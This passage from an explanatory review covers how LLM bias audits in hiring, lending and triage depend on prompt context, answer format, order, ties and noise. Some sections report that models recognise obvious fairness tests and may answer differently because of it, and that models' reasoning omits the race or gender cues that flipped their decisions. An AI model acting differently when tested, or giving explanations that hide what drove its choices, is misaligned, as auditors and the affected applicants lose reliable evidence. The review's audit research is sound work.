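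Real lenders had denied every application in the study. Many were probably weak or borderline, and a change of tract is more likely to alter the decision on a borderline application than on a strong one. The gaps therefore don't show how often the models would turn down mortgage applicants in general. The applications also included no credit score, savings or employment history, so the models may have relied on the tract because they lacked better information. And since every application started in a minority tract, the study didn't test what happens when an applicant's house is moved from a White tract to a minority one.

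The four models have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models a large lender would probably use. Agarwal and colleagues also prompted three of the models in a format other than the one used in training, which could have weakened the instructions against bias in particular.

Even so, the results for Llama 3.1 8B are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has one general bias for or against a group. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, it favoured Black names more than any other model did, by three points. In the mortgage audit, it denied loans in majority-Black tracts 10 to 16 points more often than in White ones. The audits used different tasks and different cues, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the direction. But an employer or lender couldn't have predicted either result from the other.

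### Adding the employer to a hiring prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that look unbiased with a short hiring prompt stay that way with a longer one. They added names and pronouns to just over a hundred real résumés from information technology workers to signal race and gender. The short prompt asked whether to interview the candidate and included one of four instructions against bias. The longer one kept the instruction and added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to interview only roughly the top 10% of candidates.

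The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates when models answered only yes or no, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the rate was higher for Black candidates.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
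| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Any gaps between men and women favoured women and were generally smaller. The wording of the instruction mattered, but none of the four versions worked reliably. One explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash still selected Black candidates for interview 10.8 percentage points more often when given that instruction and Meta's details.

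Meta's careers page says it wants many different voices, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed all such language, and the gaps stayed about the same size. The gaps also appeared with details from General Motors and from Palantir, for a job in Texas.

Part of the explanation may be that the longer prompt made the models stricter. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt and 40% with Meta's details. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few candidates near the borderline, so a slight preference for one group changes few decisions. The same preference would change more if the model accepted about half. This fits the four open models in the table, where the two that accepted the fewest candidates had by far the largest gaps.

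It also fits the results when the models wrote a short explanation before answering. In that setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o accepted most candidates and showed much smaller gaps when given only Meta's details. When Karvonen and Marks added the strict selection rule, acceptance fell and the gaps came back.

Strictness can't fully explain the gap, though. With the short prompt and one of the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82% of candidates and favoured Black candidates by 1.4 points. With Meta's details and a different instruction, it again accepted about 82%, but the gap was 7.5 points. Something in the longer prompt seems to have changed how the model weighed the candidates, but the experiment doesn't show what.

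The longer prompt still differed from a real job advertisement in that it said a great deal about the company's culture but described the job only as a mid-level role in information technology. A list of specific requirements would have given the models more information and might have reduced the gaps.

### A college in place of a name

Another of Karvonen and Marks' tests is more relevant to employers that redact names, because it used résumés without them. The researchers added one line to each résumé saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown University and Emory University signalled a White one. The researchers chose colleges of roughly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

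All four open models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges when the prompt included Meta's details. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap was about 7.6 points for Mistral Small and Gemma 3 12B and about 2.5 points for the other two. Removing names would therefore have left much of the gap in place.

A college signals more than race, and with only two pairs of colleges, the gap could partly reflect differences in reputation. Karvonen and Marks have better evidence that race was involved. Using a separate set of prompts that mentioned no colleges, they found signals of race and gender in the models' internal activity, then edited that activity to suppress them. The average gap fell to about two points or less in every model, which would be surprising if the models had been responding only to reputation.

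### What the written reasoning left out

A recruiter who suspected a problem might read the model's explanations, but Karvonen and Marks found none that mentioned race or gender in the conditions where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed significant gaps. They checked the explanations with keyword searches and with GPT-4o as a reviewer.

Those explanations were only a sentence or two long, so the researchers also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before it answers. In 63 résumés where its decision had changed with the candidate's race or gender, they again found no mention of race or gender. One résumé described an IT specialist with a long military career. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model called the experience transferable and recommended an interview. When he was named Todd Baker, it counted the mainly military background against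 him and rejected him. Each explanation would seem reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to see the inconsistency.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads sample applications, proposes features that might affect decisions, and writes versions of each application with the feature strengthened or removed. The researchers looked for features that significantly changed the decisions but that the model making them cited as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

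Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks' résumés and asked for reasoning before each decision. Five of the models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or similar cues, mostly by three to five points, without mentioning gender or race in their reasoning. The gaps were smaller than the largest ones Karvonen and Marks found, and Arcuschin and colleagues attribute this to asking for reasoning first.

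Grok 4.1 Fast's responses disclosed more than those of the other models. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and some responses included speculation about a candidate's race based on the name. But of 30 features that influenced the other models without appearing in their reasoning, 17 had no significant effect on Grok, so its record reflects fewer detectable effects as well as more disclosure.

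The same study included invented loan applications, and the results went in the opposite direction from those of the mortgage audit. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often and applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 points more often. QwQ-32B favoured names associated with minorities by 2.2 points. Here the cue described the applicant, whereas Agarwal and colleagues changed a statistic about the district. The models also differed, and either difference might explain the disagreement. A lender would need to test both kinds of cue on the model it plans to use, as well as the wording of the application, since both Gemma 3 models approved formally worded applications three to four points more often than informal ones.

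### Whether the employer still matters in newer models

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested date from 2025 or earlier, and later audits have mostly found smaller gaps. Gao and colleagues also put a real company's name in the prompt, with a job title and location, and found racial gaps of at most about three points in models from 2024 onwards. A company's name alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce a ten-point gap. But their prompt didn't describe the company's culture or set a strict selection rule, so it didn't repeat the conditions that produced the larger gaps in 2025.

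The preference for women has appeared outside American companies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese prompts, Japanese companies and résumés in the standard Japanese format. All five models favoured women, even when instructed to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men, but it tested salary estimates rather than hiring decisions. Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés in which a placeholder replaced nearly every employer's name. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and this accounted for a good part of the gap. Models can favour one gender in hiring and the other in pay, as *Quantifying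 Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found, so this doesn't contradict the hiring results.

The newest models in these audits are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had them rate CVs on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. The researchers added either a name or an explicit statement of gender, ethnicity or origin. Neither model showed a significant change in average score or in rank.

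This is encouraging, but the models were also inconsistent. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran identical CVs repeatedly, about 30% of the places on GPT-6 Luna's shortlists and about 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's went to different candidates. That much variation could hide a small demographic effect. Rating a CV against fixed criteria also leaves less room for judgement than deciding whether someone belongs in the top 10%. Someone would have to test these models with Karvonen and Marks' longer prompt to find out whether an employer's details affect them.

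### The task stated in the prompt

The purpose of a request can change how a model compares the same options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, for example by which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. They asked the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The model reasoned within that task and then picked a country.

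Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on each question between every pair of tasks. The choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models. The researchers then tested Llama 3.3 70B with changes that robustness checks normally use. Rewording the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, made a significant difference in 8 of 150, about what chance alone would produce. Changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60.

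Asking the question with no task attached also skewed the answers. On matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, all five models ranked richer countries higher than usual when the question came on its own, and lower than usual when they were writing a video script. A short test prompt can therefore produce a slant that the live system doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

Choosing between countries is very different from choosing between applicants. The gap between the rankings of richer and poorer countries changed by almost two places out of 15 on matters of taste, but by less than half a place on factual questions. A résumé contains many facts, which should make the model's judgement more consistent for clearly strong and clearly weak candidates, but judgements of borderline candidates depend more on taste.

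*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) offers some more direct evidence for hiring and lending. It varied the place, year, writing style and supposed observer in a stereotype test, and found that these details shifted the answers of 13 models. Similar changes also shifted recommendations in short hiring and lending scenarios, but the paper tested only four models on those scenarios and describes the results as exploratory.

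An auditor should start from the complete prompt that the employer or lender will use, including the company text, the selection rule and the required answer format. Testing ten rewordings of a short prompt is not enough, because the results can be consistent across all ten without revealing the effect of the company text. The test should also accept about as many applicants as the live system does, since a lenient prompt can mask a preference. If a gap appears, the auditor can remove one part of the prompt at a time to look for the cause.

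The model needs to be tested again after any edit to the prompt. This is a particular problem for an employer that buys screening software, because the vendor may have audited the model with a generic prompt before the employer added a description of the company and told the model to be selective.

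## Choosing how the model is asked to decide

In the prompt, an auditor describes the applicant and the employer and specifies the type of answer, which can be a score for one case, a yes-or-no decision, a choice between two people or a ranking of several. Each format resembles a real use, but each can leave some inconsistencies in the model's decisions undetected.

| Format | Real use it resembles | What it can hide |
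|---|---|---|
| Score for one case | Scoring applications as they arrive, then sorting them | A preference too small to move a rounded score |
| Yes or no | Approving a loan, shortlisting, sending a patient to urgent care | Any preference, if nearly everyone gets the same answer |
| Choice between two | Picking one of two finalists | Whether the model had any reason to prefer the winner |
| Ranking of several | Ordering a shortlist or a waiting list | Effects of the order of the list and of who else is on it |

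Asking a model for a score usually reveals more than asking for a yes or no. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models judge 210 résumés for 14 jobs in six formats. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. In a bias audit, a format whose results barely change when a qualification is missing will probably also miss the effect of a name. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names in any of the models.

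### One CV or two

The same models can look biased when they compare two people and nearly neutral when they judge each person alone. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. One CV had a woman's name and the other a man's, and each pair appeared again with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women. When the models scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no model showed a significant difference on its own.

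These results don't contradict each other. Suppose a woman's name raises a CV's underlying rating by a twentieth of a point, and the model gives whole-number scores. The name will change the score only when the CV is already close to the boundary between two numbers. But if the model has to choose between two equally good CVs, a twentieth of a point could decide the choice every time.

The more relevant result depends on how the employer uses the model. Rozado notes that employers often choose among similar finalists at the end of a search, which makes the paired result relevant at that stage. Separate scores are a better guide for an employer that only wants to screen out clearly unqualified applicants.

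Rozado also replaced the names with labels. When every man was "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for a preference for men. This apparent preference disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between the sexes. An employer that replaces names with labels should therefore assign the labels at random.

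### When the format reversed the result

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that changing the format could reverse the direction of a racial gap. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, based on real GoFundMe campaigns, and added names that suggested the claimant's race and gender, producing 600 versions. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

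In the ratings, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below White ones. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 below, though that could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. These effects are tiny. A penalty of 0.067 positions is equivalent to one Asian claimant in fifteen dropping by one place.

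The way Lukk presented the appeals had more effect on how the models divided the money. In the transparent version, the appeals in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names, and the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and Lukk balanced the stories across races over many prompts. The median model then split the money equally in only 2% of the prompts that varied race. An equal share was $2,500, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

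Some of that increase may be noise. The averages count the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random variation raises them instead of cancelling out, and random variation is greater when the stories differ. Whatever the true figure, the reason for the claimant's hardship mattered more than race. Claimants who blamed an outside cause received $469 more than those who blamed their own choices.

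### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and paired every profile with the 40 names Lukk had used.

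The models rated each profile from 1 to 5 and made a yes-or-no decision on whether to shortlist the candidate, approve the credit or send the patient to urgent care. They also ranked profiles four at a time, with ties allowed. As in Lukk's study, some lists contained one profile under four names, and others contained profiles of different quality to disguise the comparison.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three racial groups against White applicants and women against men in each of three formats and three domains. None was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Their main test, which asked whether the result for Black job candidates would differ between rating and ranking, found no reversal. Its margin of error was wide enough that it could have missed a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported, so the results for each format, which are more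 precise, matter more.

The ratings came closest to repeating Lukk's finding. Black names received 0.047 points more than White ones in hiring, about half of Lukk's figure, and 0.045 more in lending, but only 0.003 more in triage. The hiring difference was positive in four of the five models. These differences suggest a small advantage for Black names in hiring and lending, although neither result remained significant after the correction. Shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points, so the advantage made almost no difference to decisions. In a smaller test of two models, the rating advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points when the models could reason before answering.

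The first set of hiring rankings was too imprecise to detect a penalty as small as Lukk's, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 disguised lists, bringing the total to 750. The combined difference between Black and White candidates was 0.008 positions, and the data ruled out a penalty above 0.052, which is below the 0.067 that Lukk found. However, Lukk's penalty fell on Asian claimants, not Black ones.

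The study didn't extend the rankings in lending or triage. The smallest differences it could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times Lukk's figure. It could therefore have missed a ranking penalty of the published size in either domain.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them:

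| Planted gap, in positions | Recovered gap | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | No |

The check shows that the analysis would have found a large gap, but it gives much less assurance that the analysis would have found a gap of 0.067, which lies between the two sizes it couldn't reliably recover.

When the five models judged Lukk's original appeals, both differences went in the same directions as before, but both were compatible with no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal. This is hard to settle because their rankings allowed ties and their disguised lists mixed four levels of quality. If the levels were far apart, a slight preference would rarely have changed the order.

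They also didn't check how strongly the names signalled race to the models, so a weak cue could explain part of the null result. Still, *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about three models' judgements of résumés. Racial and gender effects were very small and stayed small with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit.

A mistake in assigning names produced one apparent effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's data. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43, which looked like a serious bias caused by the wording. But the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which had also scored lower with the original instruction. The gap disappeared once every group appeared equally often on every application. An auditor who tests only a sample of the possible combinations should check for this kind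 of imbalance before interpreting the results.

### Ties and forced choices

When two applications are equally good, the fair answer may be a tie, but many prompts don't allow one. Chen and Xiao tested the effect of forbidding ties in 41,717 paired comparisons. They compared résumés that had an additional section suggesting an ethnic or cultural background with versions without that section, and showed each pair in both orders.

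When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie at least 94% of the time. When it forbade them, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and minority candidates appeared to do very badly against Anglo ones. The *selection-rate ratio*, which is the minority selection rate divided by the Anglo rate, was 0.39, below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rough warning line. This apparent effect vanished when Chen and Xiao allowed ties.

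They attribute the ratio to the test format rather than ethnic bias, partly because a neutral additional section won more often than the section for any ethnic group, including the Anglo one. However, showing each pair in both orders should cancel out a preference for whichever section comes first, so position alone shouldn't produce a gap between groups. Something in the text probably influenced the choices as well.

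A forced choice is a poor way to find out whether a model has a strong ethnic preference, because even a trivial preference can break a tie. But if an employer's software must choose one applicant, it will also have to break ties, and the employer needs to know who benefits. The forced result then shows what would happen to applicants, however weak the preference.

Whether ties are allowed may also explain why some studies find large gaps in rankings. In *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues had four models rank identical résumés with names from four groups. White women came first in 40% of trials and Black men came last in 34.7%, when equal treatment would give 25% for each. When the models scored the same résumés separately, the scores differed by less than one point out of 100. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, where the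 prompt explicitly permitted ties, the models tied every set of identical profiles. The studies also used different models, so the tie rule may not be the whole explanation.

Allowing ties doesn't always remove a gap between groups. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates. Some models favoured women and Black candidates when they had to choose, and the overall pattern was the same when they could abstain. Comparisons in the Singapore study also allowed ties, and win rates still differed between groups.

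A model can also pass a test of equal treatment by declaring ties too often. Castleman and colleagues checked for this with pairs in which one résumé had more of the relevant qualifications. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly abstained on 96% of the equally qualified pairs. But when the résumés differed by one qualification, it picked the better candidate at most half the time, and almost all its errors were abstentions. An audit that allows ties should therefore include some pairs with a clear winner.

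### The order of candidates and answers

A model may favour the first candidate regardless of who it is. In Rozado's paired CVs, the first candidate won 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured that candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller effect in their disguised lists, where coming first was worth 0.11 positions. That was about twice their largest demographic estimate, but the data couldn't establish which true effect was larger.

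An auditor can stop position from distorting a group gap by putting each group first equally often, but the decisions may still be arbitrary. In such an audit, a model that always picked the first of two candidates would choose men and women at equal rates, but every decision would depend on the order of the files. The same model could produce a group gap if the order were fixed. For example, if the software sorts applicants by surname before removing the names, position may still vary with ethnicity.

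The effect of position can depend on whether the decision is good or bad for the person chosen. Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute tested 20 models on promotions, loans and other favourable outcomes, and the models chose the person presented first 57.2% of the time. When the question was whom to lay off, evict or deport, the effect was much weaker or absent. The preference for women seen in favourable decisions also disappeared, and the models chose men 51.3% of the time. Auditors who test only promotions therefore can't assume that their results apply to layoffs.

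The order of the possible answers matters too. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested several ordinary language models and decision models, which return a structured answer instead of writing text. Companies already use one of the decision models, Jev, to score job candidates. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions twice, swapping the first two answers the second time.

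The share of answers that changed ranged from 0.0% to 72.6%, depending on the model and the topic. Rerunning the questions in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of answers, so ordinary variation between runs can't account for the largest figures. One model, Von, was designed so that the order of the options doesn't affect its answers, and none of its answers changed in this test.

Yes-or-no questions had a similar problem. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so its probability of identifying the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The model was giving the same answer regardless of the sentences' content, but its average is close to 0.5 and could be mistaken for neutrality.

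An option to abstain can also hide a preference. On ambiguous questions, Jev chose an answer such as "can't be determined" 99.5% of the time, so its decisions showed almost no bias. But among the small probabilities it gave to the other answers, the stereotyped answer tended to get the higher one. If a model reports probabilities, an auditor should save them along with the decisions.

These benchmarks show that the layout of a question can determine the model's answer, and an audit of redacted applications could have the same problem. But the benchmarks name the groups, such as "poor people" and "rich people", so they don't show how a model treats someone whose group is withheld from the record.

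### Tests that models recognise

Models often recognise an obvious fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. When a list repeated one profile under names from four races, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a set of options. When they answered in their own words, they described 89% of these lists as fairness or bias tests.

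Lukk suggests that models may have divided the money equally in the transparent prompts because they recognised the test and gave the socially desirable answer, or because the prompts resembled bias tests in their training data. It's also possible that the models were right to treat equal claims equally. Lukk argues that the behaviour is specific to protected attributes, because the models did not split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the hardship.

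That comparison is not quite fair, because a model might treat the cause as a good reason to give one person more. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, with profiles that differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models tied all of these lists too, so the ties are not specific to race. But they also described 89% of the hobby lists as fairness tests, so the experiment can't distinguish equal treatment of equal candidates from a reaction to being tested.

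A tie on an obvious test doesn't show how the model would treat the same person in an ordinary pile of applications. Disguised lists are more informative, provided the disguise works. When models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised lists as fairness tests. When the question was multiple-choice, they identified 70% as fairness tests, but also 74% of lists with no racial comparison. Offering "fairness test" as an option evidently prompts models to choose it, so an auditor should use an open question to check whether the disguise works.

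### Choosing a format for an audit

The main test should use the same format and tie rule as the live system. If a lender's model approves or denies one application at a time, the auditor should test that decision. Also asking for a score on the same application can reveal preferences that the yes-or-no answer does not show. If an employer's model ranks batches of résumés, the auditor should build batches of the same size from applications of varied quality. Some candidates should be close enough in quality that a small preference could change their order.

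Every version of the cue should appear equally often on every application and in every position. The auditor should rotate the labels and the answer options, and ask yes-or-no questions in both directions. Some lists should contain no demographic difference, to show how large a gap arises by chance. Others should contain a planted gap about the size of the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

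The Manhattan Institute report recommends averaging a model's decisions over several random orders. This works only if both the live system and the audit do it. If the audit averages over ten orders but an employer runs each batch once, the audit will make the model look more consistent than it is for that employer.

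## Measuring inconsistency and separating it from chance

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 loan applications through a lender's model twice, once with an address in setting A and once with an address in setting B. The decisions come out like this:

| | Approved in B | Denied in B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 490 | 40 |
| Denied in A | 70 | 400 |

The flip rate, the share of pairs with different decisions, is (70 + 40) / 1,000, or 11%. The model denied 470 applications in A and 440 in B, so the group gap is three percentage points. The 890 pairs with matching decisions cancel out of the gap, which depends only on the difference between 70 and 40.

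Chance could account for some of that difference. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number denied only in A and *c* the number denied only in B. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(110 − 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.0104

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about 1 to 5 points.

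*McNemar's test*, which Agarwal and colleagues used on their mortgage decisions, looks only at the flips. If the setting had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the 110 flips would split roughly 55 to 55. The test statistic grows as the split becomes more lopsided:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 110 = 8.18

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value this large about 0.4% of the time, so the setting probably affected the decisions.

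An auditor who treated the two runs as separate groups of 1,000 people would have missed this. The usual test for separate groups gives a *z* of 1.35, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, because its noise estimate includes the ordinary differences between applicants, which pairing removes.

Now suppose the model denied 55 applications only in A and 55 only in B. The flip rate is still 11%, but the flips cancel out, so the gap and McNemar's statistic are both zero.

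### The four-fifths rule

American employers usually see the gap expressed as a selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The approval rates in the lending example are 53% and 56%, so the ratio is 0.95 and the model would pass comfortably.

The ratio depends heavily on how common approval is. Approval rates of 10% and 7% give a ratio of 0.7, which fails. Rates of 98% and 96% give 0.98, even though the second group is denied twice as often.

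A small employer can also fall below 0.8 by chance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that American guidance therefore also calls for a statistically significant difference. Such a result can start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. A 2025 executive order put this part of discrimination law under scrutiny, and the paper describes the law's future as unclear.

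### Changes in the probability of a yes

A model's probability of approving someone can shift without changing the decision. Tamkin and colleagues measured such shifts in 2023 by recording the probability that Claude 2.0 gave to "yes" in each of their 70 decision questions, which ranged from mortgages and visas to parole and organ transplants. They converted each probability *p* to *log-odds*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtracted the log-odds for a 60-year-old white man. A positive difference meant the model favoured the other person.

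"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" tested Claude 2.0 on 9,450 prompts that stated a person's age, race and gender, covering every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races. Other prompts stated only the age and used a name to suggest race and gender. When the attributes were explicit, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. When names were used instead, the racial advantages were much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant. An audit that states an attribute may therefore overestimate its effect on decisions when a lender withholds it.

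Log-odds can make a change look larger or smaller than it would to a lender counting approvals. A rise in the approval rate from 50% to 54% is a change of 0.16 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 94% is a change of 0.55. The larger figure makes some sense, since the second rise cuts denials from 10% to 6%. But an auditor who reports log-odds should also give the change in percentage points, because four more people in a hundred get a loan in both cases.

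### How often identical prompts give different answers

Some of the 110 flips might have happened even with the same address, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The noise floor measures how often these chance flips occur. In its simplest form, it is the flip rate between two runs of an identical prompt.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured run-to-run variation in a clinical agent that takes a patient through several steps from triage to prescribing. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each and compared six yes-or-no decisions between every pair of runs of the same case. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria.

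All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the instability came from a minority of contested cases. An auditor who tests only clear cases will measure a noise floor that is too low for borderline applicants.

The floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates. An auditor therefore can't use one model's floor for another. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, eliminated the disagreements in three of the four models Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. But the decisions of a model they accessed through an online service still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons.

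### What remains of the 11%

Suppose identical prompts give different decisions 6% of the time, averaged over the two settings. It is tempting to subtract this from the 11% and conclude that the address changed the decision for 5% of applicants. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why that is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision,

expected flip rate = average noise floor + average of *δ*²

where *δ* is the difference between an applicant's probability of approval in the two settings. The remaining five points are therefore an average of squared differences, and very different situations can produce it:

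- The address completely reverses the decision for 50 of the 1,000 applicants, and chance flips another 60.
- The address turns a certain decision into a coin toss for 200 applicants. About 100 of those decisions flip, and chance flips about 10 among everyone else.

Both situations have a flip rate of 11% and an average floor of 6%, but the address affects four times as many people in the second.

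Squaring also makes small differences almost disappear. Suppose a model approves every applicant with a probability of 50% in A and 60% in B. This ten-point gap is large, but the flip rate between A and B is 50%, only one point above the average noise floor of 49% (50% in A and 48% in B). An auditor who measured the floor only in A would see no excess.

So a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence of fairness. The gap and McNemar's test are better at detecting a consistent preference, since chance flips are equally likely to go either way. The 6% floor doesn't reduce the three-point gap in the lending example, and McNemar's test already accounts for the possibility that all 110 flips were random. These measures can still miss an address that helps some applicants and hurts as many others. To find those applicants, an auditor has to run each case many times in both settings and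 compare its approval rates.

### Irrelevant edits and paraphrases

Rerunning an identical prompt measures only how much the answers vary between runs. A model might give the same answer every time and still answer differently after any change in wording.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that assess call-centre staff. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 10.57% of its judgements after edits that should not have mattered, and none when the input stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% after the edits and 9.00% when the input stayed the same. Chance could therefore explain most of DeepSeek-R1's changes but none of Haiku's. This doesn't prove that Haiku was responding to what the edits implied about a person, because a meaningless edit might have changed just as many judgements.

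An auditor can check this by making a similar change that carries no demographic information. In the lending example, the auditor would replace one address in A with another address in A. If this flips 10% of decisions, most of the original 11% probably reflects sensitivity to addresses in general.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for four retrieval models, which rank résumés by how closely they match a job advertisement. They took the top five résumés for each job and changed the name on each to suggest a different race or gender. Nearly half dropped out of the top five, but replacing a name with another from the same group had about the same effect. For Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 72.76% of the résumés out of the top five.

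This doesn't show that the models are unbiased. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed 63% of the top five résumés out of the top five, while the opposite change pushed out only 28%. If the model had reacted to names at random, the two figures should have been similar. The model was both unstable and biased towards men, and only comparing the two directions revealed the bias.

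Other irrelevant details may affect decisions more than demographic ones do. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), demographic changes flipped 2.2% of decisions, while cues about authority flipped 5.8%.

Paraphrases test whether the results depend on wording. The auditor rewords the application or the instruction without changing the meaning, then checks how many decisions change within each setting and whether the gap remains. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in the first person, as formal lists, as lists of pros and cons, and in emotional language, and found much the same pattern of bias. A gap that appears with only one wording is a poor basis for a claim about the model, though it still matters to an employer that uses that wording.

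### Inconsistency in criminal sentencing

The largest flip rates in this literature come from sentencing. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) varied 65 details, one at a time, in 1,100 Chinese court documents. Some details, such as gender or wealth, described the defendant or victim, and others described the judge, the lawyers or the procedure. The models predicted the defendant's sentence from prompts that stated these details openly.

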